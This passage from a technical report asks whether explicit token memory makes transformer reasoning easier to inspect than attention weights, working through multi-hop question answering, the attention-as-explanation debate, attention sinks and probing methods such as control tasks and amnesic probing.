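# Whether explicit token memory makes transformer reasoning easier to inspect than attention representations

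## The question and the tests for an answer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Some researchers add a memory, which is a set of slots, separate from the text, that hold information the model may need later. In one family of designs, the model copies selected words from a document into these slots, then answers a question with access to those words. The designers call this memory interpretable because people can read its contents, which they can't do with a vector. But reading the stored words doesn't show whether the answer came from them.

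### What a transformer does with a text

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. The network first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector with 512 numbers in the basic version of the original model. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position and passes the sum through a stack of layers. The part of the original model that read the input had six layers. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector per position. A position's vector at a given layer is its representation there.

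In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The feed-forward network is two linear maps with a simple nonlinear step between them. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector they received, so a representation accumulates contributions as it passes through the layers.

Attention happens in units called heads. In a head, each position *i* computes three new vectors from its current one, using matrices learned in training: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query of position *i* with the key of every position *j*, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

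$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that position *j* contributes to the average at position *i*. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

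$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The original transformer ran eight attention heads in parallel in each layer and combined their outputs. One reason was that a single head averages over positions, which reduces what Vaswani and colleagues call "effective resolution", while several heads can attend to different positions separately. Years before similar claims were made for token memory, they also remarked that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit, and pointed to heads whose weights seemed to follow the structure of a sentence.

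### Questions that take several steps

Much of the testing of such memory designs uses multi-hop question answering, where the model has to combine facts from different places in a text. A hop is one step in the chain of reasoning. The best-known dataset of such questions is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). This report uses one of its questions as an example throughout: "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" *Uncertainty Guided Global Memory Improves Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Sagirova and Burtsev, 2023), which proposed the word-storing design at issue, uses the same example. Two sentences support the answer. One gives Derrickson's date of birth and describes him as "an American director, screenwriter and producer". The other gives Wood's full name and dates, and describes him as "an American filmmaker, actor, writer, producer, and director".

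Both men were American, so the answer is yes. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several language models, breaks the question into three hops: find one nationality, find the other, and compare them. Most researchers would still call it a two-hop question, because "hop" usually refers to a separate context the reader needs, not an inference, as *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) explains.

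The Derrickson and Wood example is a comparison question, so its two lookups are independent. In a bridge question, the second lookup depends on the first. To find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify Thom Yorke, then find his birth date. About four in five HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). The Derrickson and Wood example can therefore show what a memory contains, but not whether the model used the result of one hop in the next.

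Five datasets recur in the research:

- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, marking the sentences needed for each answer (the supporting facts).
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, by Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions generated from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, each with the chain of facts that leads to its answer.
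- MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, made by chaining single-hop questions together.
- bAbI, by Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, is a set of 20 toy tasks in which, for instance, John is in the playground, John picks up the football, and the model has to say where the football is.
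- BABILong, by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, hides the bAbI sentences inside the text of books, in ready-made sets of up to 10 million tokens.

MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA are still in use: *ConRAG* (2026), on inferring multi-hop relations, works with both.

In the standard HotpotQA setting, the model gets ten paragraphs: the two that the question was based on and eight distractors that a search engine picked for their similarity to the question. The answer and the supporting facts each get an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the prediction is correct) with recall (how much of the correct material it covers). A joint F1 multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before combining them. This joint score is strict by design, and the 2018 baseline of Yang and colleagues scored 41.4 on it, compared with 59.0 on answers and 66.6 on supporting facts.

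A correct answer on such a dataset does not prove that the model took every hop. Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of their sampled test questions needed only one of the two paragraphs, and later studies found the problem to be much more common. Trivedi and colleagues give a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A reader is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first. But the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer correctly without that step.

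Trivedi and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why a model might take shortcuts. If it gets each hop right with probability *p*, it completes all *k* hops with probability at most $p^k$. A shortcut that jumps to the last hop succeeds with some probability *r*, which does not shrink as *k* grows. With *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.7, the full route through four hops succeeds at most about 66% of the time, less often than the shortcut. To build MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues masked the earlier answer in each later sub-question and discarded the pairs of sub-questions that a strong model could still solve. In a model with explicit memory, the slots can likewise hold the right words while the model answers by a shortcut that doesn't use them.

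### The claim and where it comes from

The case for a separate memory starts from a complaint about transformer representations. A few layers up, the vector at the word "Derrickson" carries information about that word, its neighbours and the whole document. Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Memory Transformer* that this mixture limits the model, because storing global features (those that concern the whole text) across many positions "results in 'blurring' and makes it harder to access them". They meant access by the network itself, and their argument does not mention inspection by people. They added a few extra slots to the start of the input, and their main hypothesis was that this would improve performance on tasks such as translation. Their better variants did improve it modestly.

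Three years later, Sagirova and Burtsev made the same complaint, writing that attention-based representations "combine local and global information in the same vector". Their model, GEMFormer (Global Explicit Memory Transformer), copies into memory the words of the document that a language model is least uncertain about. They use the word "interpretable" when relating GEMFormer to earlier designs, saying that it "adapts the idea of interpretable memory by storing tokens from the input sequence".

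Accuracy was the main aim here too. The title is about better question answering, and the headline result is a gain of 1.6 points of joint F1 on HotpotQA. Sagirova and Burtsev counted how much of the supporting facts ended up in memory, but largely to understand the scores. Inspectability matters most to anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning, but it was a secondary claim in the paper, and it would be unfair to fault them for not defending it at length.

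The blurring argument is also not enough to show that token memory is easier to inspect. Burtsev and colleagues addressed the same problem with memory slots that hold vectors, which people can't read. Blurring is therefore a reason to add a separate memory, but not to fill it with words. The claim about inspectability further assumes that what a person reads in the memory is what the model went on to use.

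### Words in the slots, or vectors

Each slot in a token memory holds a vocabulary token that the model has either copied from the input or written itself, while each slot in a vector memory holds a learned vector with no fixed reading in words. Names in the literature can be misleading. For example, Burtsev and colleagues use the term "memory tokens", but the network fills those positions with vectors, so theirs is a vector memory.

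Recent work on agents, which are language models that act over many steps and use tools, makes much the same distinction. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, distinguish token-level memory, whose units are "externally accessible and inspectable", from latent memory, which is stored in a model's hidden states. Their token-level category is wider than token memory as defined here because it includes images and audio. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) also separates textual from latent memory, and says the appeal of latent memory is that the model need not re-read long histories as text. Hu and colleagues count the low readability of latent memory as an advantage for privacy.

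They make a much stronger claim about token-level memory. They write that because it is so interpretable, an agent's decisions "can be traced back to concrete memory units", and they recommend it for legal and other high-stakes work. The storage format alone can't establish that these memory units caused the decisions, because an agent could keep a readable log and still decide on other grounds.

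To use a word stored in token memory, the transformer looks up the word's embedding and passes it through the same kind of attention layers as any other input. Token memory therefore makes the contents of a slot readable without making the processing that follows any less opaque.

### Four tests

An observer who opens a memory can put four questions to it, each harder to answer than the last.

- *Readable*: can a person tell what the stored content says without a decoding tool?
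- *Relevant*: does the content overlap with the evidence that the answer requires?
- *Used*: does changing the content change the answer in the way its meaning predicts?
- *Complete*: is it true that no other route carries information on which the answer depends?

Suppose that, for the nationality question, a memory holds the words "Derrickson", "American", "Wood", "American". A researcher can read these words directly. If the same facts were stored in a slot of 512 numbers, the researcher would have to train a probe to extract them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's representations.

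Now suppose the second "American" came from the wrong sentence. *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) prints a passage for this question that includes a line describing *Ed Wood*, Tim Burton's 1994 film about the director, as American. A memory that copied the word from that line would look identical to the good one. It would pass the first test but fail the second, since a film's nationality does not establish that of its subject. To catch the error, the observer needs to know which position the word came from.

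Researchers usually measure relevance against the supporting facts, a comparison Yang and colleagues proposed as a test of a model's explainability. This standard is somewhat imprecise, because their crowd workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers. Ho and colleagues cite a more basic objection, that sorting sentences into needed and not needed is a binary classification task, and success at it does not reveal how a model reasons. Their own chains of facts are more detailed but also describe how the question should be answered.

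A memory can hold the right words from the right sentences without affecting the answer. The model might say "yes" because questions phrased like this one often had that answer in training. An intervention, a deliberate change to part of the computation, can test whether the memory matters. If the model uses the memory, replacing Derrickson's "American" with "Canadian" and changing nothing else should change the answer to "no". Emptying the slots is a weaker test. If the score drops, the model depended on the slots containing something, but the drop may only have occurred because the input was unlike anything in its training.

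Two published transcripts on this question show the difference, though in both the model works from running text, not a separate memory. In *SSRL* (2025), the text wrongly calls Derrickson a Canadian, and the model answers no and gives that as its reason. This is what one would expect to see if the model were using the text, but it is only one observation. Testing it would require running the model again with "American" in that line. *DecEx-RAG* (2025) prints the opposite case, in which a model called Search-R1 writes that Wood was American, searches for Derrickson, writes that Derrickson is American too, and then answers "No". The text is readable, relevant and correct, but the answer does not follow from it.

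The same transcript shows that a record of retrieved text can be incomplete. Search-R1 looked up only Derrickson. It stated Wood's nationality before any search, so that fact came from its training and would not appear in the record. Sagirova and Burtsev provide a rough measure of how well a model can answer from training alone. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model behind ChatGPT, the questions without any documents, and it scored an answer F1 of 19.9 on HotpotQA and 5.0 on MuSiQue. Some of that will be luck, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

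When the model reads the document alongside the memory, information can also reach the answer directly from the document. To test for this, a researcher can hold the memory fixed and change the document, for example to say that Wood was British. If the answer changes, the memory did not contain everything the answer depended on. The model may still have used the memory, since it can draw on both.

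### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

The last two tests rest on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none. Readability and relevance make a memory plausible, but its faithfulness depends on use and completeness.

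The supporting facts therefore cannot decide whether a memory is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human gold labels to test faithfulness, because an explanation has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If a model wrongly answers "no" about Derrickson and Wood because it relied on a distractor, a faithful memory would show the distractor. That memory would score badly on relevance but would be more informative than one that showed the two correct sentences.

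They also describe existing checks that come close to the last two tests. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when a researcher removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how closely the output matches the original when only those parts remain. Comprehensiveness resembles the test for use but does not require the answer to change in a predictable direction. Sufficiency falls short of completeness because a memory might be enough to answer the question even though the model also uses the document when it is available.

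Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a design's inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, which some researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until others tested it and came to doubt it. Token memory is open to the same challenge. Jacovi and Goldberg want to know how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, and they don't require perfect faithfulness, which they expect no method to reach. For a token memory, that means counting how often swapping a word in the memory changes the answer, and for which kinds of question.

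## How attention spreads information across a text

When a transformer reads that Scott Derrickson is "an American director, screenwriter and producer", his nationality is given by one word, "American". Before the first layer, the vector at "Derrickson" contains nothing about nationality, unless the model learned to associate the name with one in training. A few layers later, attention has spread the fact to several positions, and an observer can no longer find all of it at "American".

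### One fact through three layers

Take only three words, "Derrickson", "American" and "director", and suppose that every layer mixes them in the same proportions. Each word keeps 60% of its own vector. "Derrickson" takes 30% from "American" and 10% from "director", and each of the other two words takes 20% from each of its neighbours. These numbers are invented, and a real layer also transforms what it moves. The vector at "Derrickson" then has this make-up:

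| After layer | From "Derrickson" | From "American" | From "director" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 39.6% | 22.8% |

In the second layer, information from "American" reaches "Derrickson" by three routes. The position at "Derrickson" retains 60% of the 30% it already had, which is 18%. Another 18% comes directly from the position at "American", and 2% comes through "director".

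By the third layer, slightly more of the vector at "Derrickson" comes from "American" than from the name. A head in the fourth layer could retrieve the nationality by attending to "Derrickson", with almost no weight on "American". Someone who looked at that head's attention weights would think it had retrieved the name.

Where information can travel depends on the type of model. In BERT, a 2018 model from Google, every position can attend to every other. Most current language models are causal, which means each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. "American" comes after "Derrickson" in the sentence, so in a causal model the nationality can't reach the vector at that mention of the name. It can reach "director", the full stop, any later mention of Derrickson, and the question if it comes last.

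Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly each vector would respond to a small change in each input word, then expressed each word's effect as a share of the total. A word's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12, the last. The word at a position was still usually the largest contributor, but in the last two layers some other word contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the contribution from other words came from nearby ones.

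### Many contributions in one vector

Interpretability researchers call the running vector at a position, to which every layer adds its output, the residual stream. Leaving out the rescaling that transformers also apply, the vector at position *i* after *L* layers is a sum:

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{feedforward}_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The sum doesn't record which layer added what. If layer 2 added something about nationality and layer 5 something about film, a later layer receives only the total. In the arrangement that most current models use, the total also grows with depth, so each layer's share shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a recent model, Kimi K3, that replaces the plain sum with learned weights over the outputs of earlier layers.

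All the heads in a layer write to the same vector, so the vector for "director" might receive information from "American" through one head and from the preceding word through another. The basic version of BERT has 144 heads, and the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 16,128, so a picture of one head's weights shows very little of the information that moved between positions.

A vector can also hold more features than it has numbers. A feature is any property the model encodes, such as "is a person" or "is American". The simplest scheme would give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, but a vector of 768 numbers, the size used in BERT-base, has room for only 768 such directions. Many more features fit if their directions only have to be nearly at right angles. This is called superposition, and many researchers think language models rely on it.

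Superposition can be illustrated in a plane. Only two directions at right angles fit in a plane, but three arrows can be placed 120 degrees apart, each standing for a feature. A feature counts as present if the dot product of the vector with that feature's arrow is positive. If only "American" is present, its arrow gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If two features are present, their arrows give 0.5 each and the third gives −1. Both sets of readings are correct. But if all three features are present, the arrows cancel, leaving a zero vector, and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once, and even then the other features affect every reading. It also means that any single number in the vector at "Derrickson" may not correspond to his nationality.

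### Different weights, same output

Attention weights look like a way around this problem, because they are ordinary percentages attached to positions. But they don't always matter to the result. Suppose that a head attends to three positions with the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, its output is

$$0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1) + 0\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

With weights of 0, 0 and 1, the output is again (0.5, 0.5). The earlier weights make the third position look irrelevant, while these make it look like the only one that counted. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but the same ambiguity arises with nonzero weights, since 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also give this output, as do infinitely many other combinations.

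Brunner and colleagues proved that in long texts, a head's attention weights can normally change without affecting its output. A head that attends to *n* tokens has *n* weights, which must sum to one, so *n* − 1 of them are free. The output is determined by a vector of length $d_v$, and fixing that vector removes at most $d_v$ degrees of freedom, leaving at least $n - d_v - 1$. Because softmax weights are all above zero, a small enough shift in one of the remaining directions still gives valid weights. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 dimensions in which a head's weights could change without affecting its output. The result also applies to HotpotQA, where the ten paragraphs for each question total far more than 64 tokens.

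Anyone with access to the model can print the attention weights, so nobody needs to infer them from the output. The result matters because different weights, emphasizing other words, would have produced the same output. However, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. When the key vectors have few dimensions, the head may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights.

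Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. The subtraction changes nothing in texts of up to 64 tokens, but beyond that, effective attention resembles the raw weights less and less as the text gets longer. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's middle layers put a great deal of weight on the separator, a marker between passages. That peak disappears in effective attention. However, some of the corrected weights can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps them as shares.

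### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Their experiments mostly used LSTMs with an attention layer on top. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a state from each word to the next.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with another measure of importance, how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets, and was 0.23, 0.17 and 0.30 on the bAbI tasks that need one, two and three supporting facts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected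 that the LSTM had lowered the correlations by mixing the words before attention was applied. A transformer repeats this mixing in every layer.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, the model put most of its weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many of their examples. Recognising diabetes from hospital notes was an exception, because those predictions depend on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

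In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the attention weights of chosen items to zero in models that sort texts by topic or rating. In one family of models, they removed either the item with the highest weight or a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision. They also removed items one after another until the decision flipped. This often took fewer removals when they ordered items using gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each weight, than when they ordered them by attention weight. In models that did not mix information between words before applying attention, far fewer removals were enough, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order.

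Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but did not accept the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights, which helps explain why shuffling the weights made little difference there. The gap was larger on the diabetes task, where the model scored 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned weights.

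They then successfully trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. To compare the new attention weights with the originals, they gave each set to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. The network scored 0.753 on diabetes and 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, but only 0.503 and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. On another task, telling types of anaemia apart, both sets did equally well. The original weights had usually captured something about which words matter, even though a model could reach the same predictions without them.

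I think the critics of attention as explanation have the stronger case. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention weights are informative, but they also trained models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights. They conceded that these imitators are a problem for anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, attention weights can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (accurate about how the model reached its prediction).

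Researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over sentences to explain predictions of which laws apply to a legal case, and tests the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights. However, large language models can give a wrong answer even when their attention weights favor the right token. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) found that when 15 such models missed a repeated letter, their most important heads had usually attended to the correct earlier letter.

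### Corrections for mixing

Raw attention weights refer to positions in the layer below, whose vectors are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace them back to the input words. The simpler one, attention rollout, is the calculation in the three-word example above. It averages the heads in each layer, gives half the weight to what a position keeps of itself, and multiplies the layers together:

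$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(l)} = A^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, and *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for each position's own vector. $R^{(0)}$ equals *I*, and $R^{(l)}$ estimates how much of each input word has reached each position. The other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass from a word to a position. A route of several steps can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route.

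Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the methods with gradients on a compact version of BERT that classified the sentiment of sentences. There, raw attention, rollout and flow all correlated weakly with the gradients (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14).

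Their tests didn't cover causal models, where early words are visible to more positions and so collect more weight under both methods. They recommended correcting for this first. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a causal model and tested how well it identified the relevant words in a question-answering task. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and observes the effect. The adaptation may partly explain rollout's low score, since rollout was not designed for causal models. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the values, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that its results describe the rollout calculation, not the exact path of the model's vectors.

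A head multiplies each value by its weight, so a token's contribution depends on both. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example: a vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes twice as much as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1. To account for both, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value after the head's output matrix. In BERT, the separator often got a large weight but had a short vector, so it contributed little. Common words also had short vectors, although their weights were not noticeably lower than those of rare words. For the nationality question, a head might give a comma more weight than "American" and still take most of its content from "American".

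### Attention sinks

In current language models, the first position often receives the most attention, whatever token is there. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such positions "attention sinks". It found that a model's performance collapsed when the model no longer kept the start of a long text, and recovered once it kept the first four tokens.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even if nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the weight has to go somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first position is a convenient place in a causal model, because every later position can attend to it and its vector takes in nothing from the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports the role of the softmax by showing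 that models with up to a billion parameters formed no sinks when they used a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention weight on average. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. They also examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing.

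Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow mixing. They changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. Without the start marker, the change spread much further to other positions. Part of that spread may come from damage to the model, since removing the marker can break a network that always had it in training. In one of their small models, removing it raised the prediction error (the loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. Their other evidence, which doesn't have this problem, is that small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts, where there is more to mix, formed many.

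A sink may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. Designers of image models have also added spare positions, called register tokens, in response to similar behaviour. An observer therefore can't delete the first column of an attention map and trust the rest.

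Some newer models have much weaker sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output towards zero, so a head with nothing to contribute no longer needs a sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters, and that Kimi K3 uses the same idea. Their own gated models, with about a million parameters, did not show the effect. Attention maps from gated models should look cleaner, but they must also be corrected for the gate, because a high weight has little effect in a head whose gate is nearly shut.

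### What remains of the blurring complaint

Burtsev and colleagues complained of blurring but did not measure how far information spreads. It does spread, at least in BERT, where Brunner and colleagues found a word's share falling to 10.7%. But the same experiments showed that the original word could usually still be identified. They trained a linear map from BERT's vectors back to the input embeddings and picked the closest word in the sentence. In the last layer, this identified the correct word 93% of the time.

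That task is easier than it sounds, because the map only had to choose among the tokens of one text, 58 on average, and find the word at its own position, where the residual stream preserves it best. It is harder to tell whether the vector at "Derrickson" holds "American". Researchers usually study that kind of question with probes or, more recently, with circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a model's internal features. The form of the information also changes with depth. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of the words in layers 11 and 12.

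The result is evidence against the complaint as it applies to the network itself, though it is not decisive. Heads compute their queries, keys and values with linear maps, so they can in principle use content that a linear map can recover. They may still fail to use it, as Gong's models did with information that a probe recovered almost perfectly. The complaint is right that a person can't read the information directly, since nobody can look at a late vector at "Derrickson" and see a nationality. But it is wrong if it means that the information is lost, because a tool trained for that layer may well find the nationality.

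## How researchers test whether a model uses what it stores

The vector at the token "Derrickson" may contain the fact that he is American even if the model doesn't use that fact to produce its answer. Researchers use probes to find out what a vector contains, and interventions to find out how its contents affect the answer. The two methods often give different results, so a claim that a model used something needs evidence from an intervention.

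### Training a probe

To look for nationality in a model's vectors, a researcher runs the model on sentences about many people and saves the vector at each person's name, always from the same layer. The researcher labels each vector with the person's nationality, trains a classifier on most of the labelled vectors, and tests it on people who were not in the training set. The model itself doesn't change. The classifier is often linear:

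$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the saved vector, and the classifier learns $W$ and $b$. The matrix $W$ has one row per nationality, and the classifier gives a nationality a high probability when $h$ points in a similar direction to that nationality's row.

The test score means little on its own. If 85% of the people in the sample are American, a classifier that always answers "American" is right 85% of the time. A flexible probe can also learn the task itself. Even if the vectors only identified each word, the probe could learn from enough examples which words go with which labels, and the researcher would credit the model with what the probe had learned.

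Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. For the control task, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred, so "director" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can only memorise them word by word. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

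$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, giving it a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that a probe can identify words more easily there.

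Random labels are an imperfect control. If vectors make a word's identity easy to read, a probe will also learn random labels easily, and the high control score then reflects the vectors as well as the probe. This problem affected *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

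Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. Researchers also adapt controls to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning recovered correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a vector came. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes outscored this control, with an average difference in AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random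 negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Information that a task does not need

Even a selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on data where they knew that one property was useless. In one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example.

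They next probed the trained networks for tense, using other sentences in both tenses. For one network, an LSTM that read each sentence in both directions, the probe scored 82.8%, where chance was 50%. It scored 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Most of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

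In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this useless information. None of these networks was a transformer, but large language models have much bigger vectors and learn from text of every kind, so there is good reason to expect their vectors to contain a great deal that any particular answer doesn't need.

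### Removing a property from the vectors

If a model performs just as well after a researcher has removed a property, it did not need that property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a procedure. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the commonest label. To delete a single direction, given by a vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, it subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

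$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The rest of the model then runs on the altered vectors. Deleting any direction can hurt accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested BERT on naming the word at each position, with the word visible in the input. Before any deletion, BERT got about 94% right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
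|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

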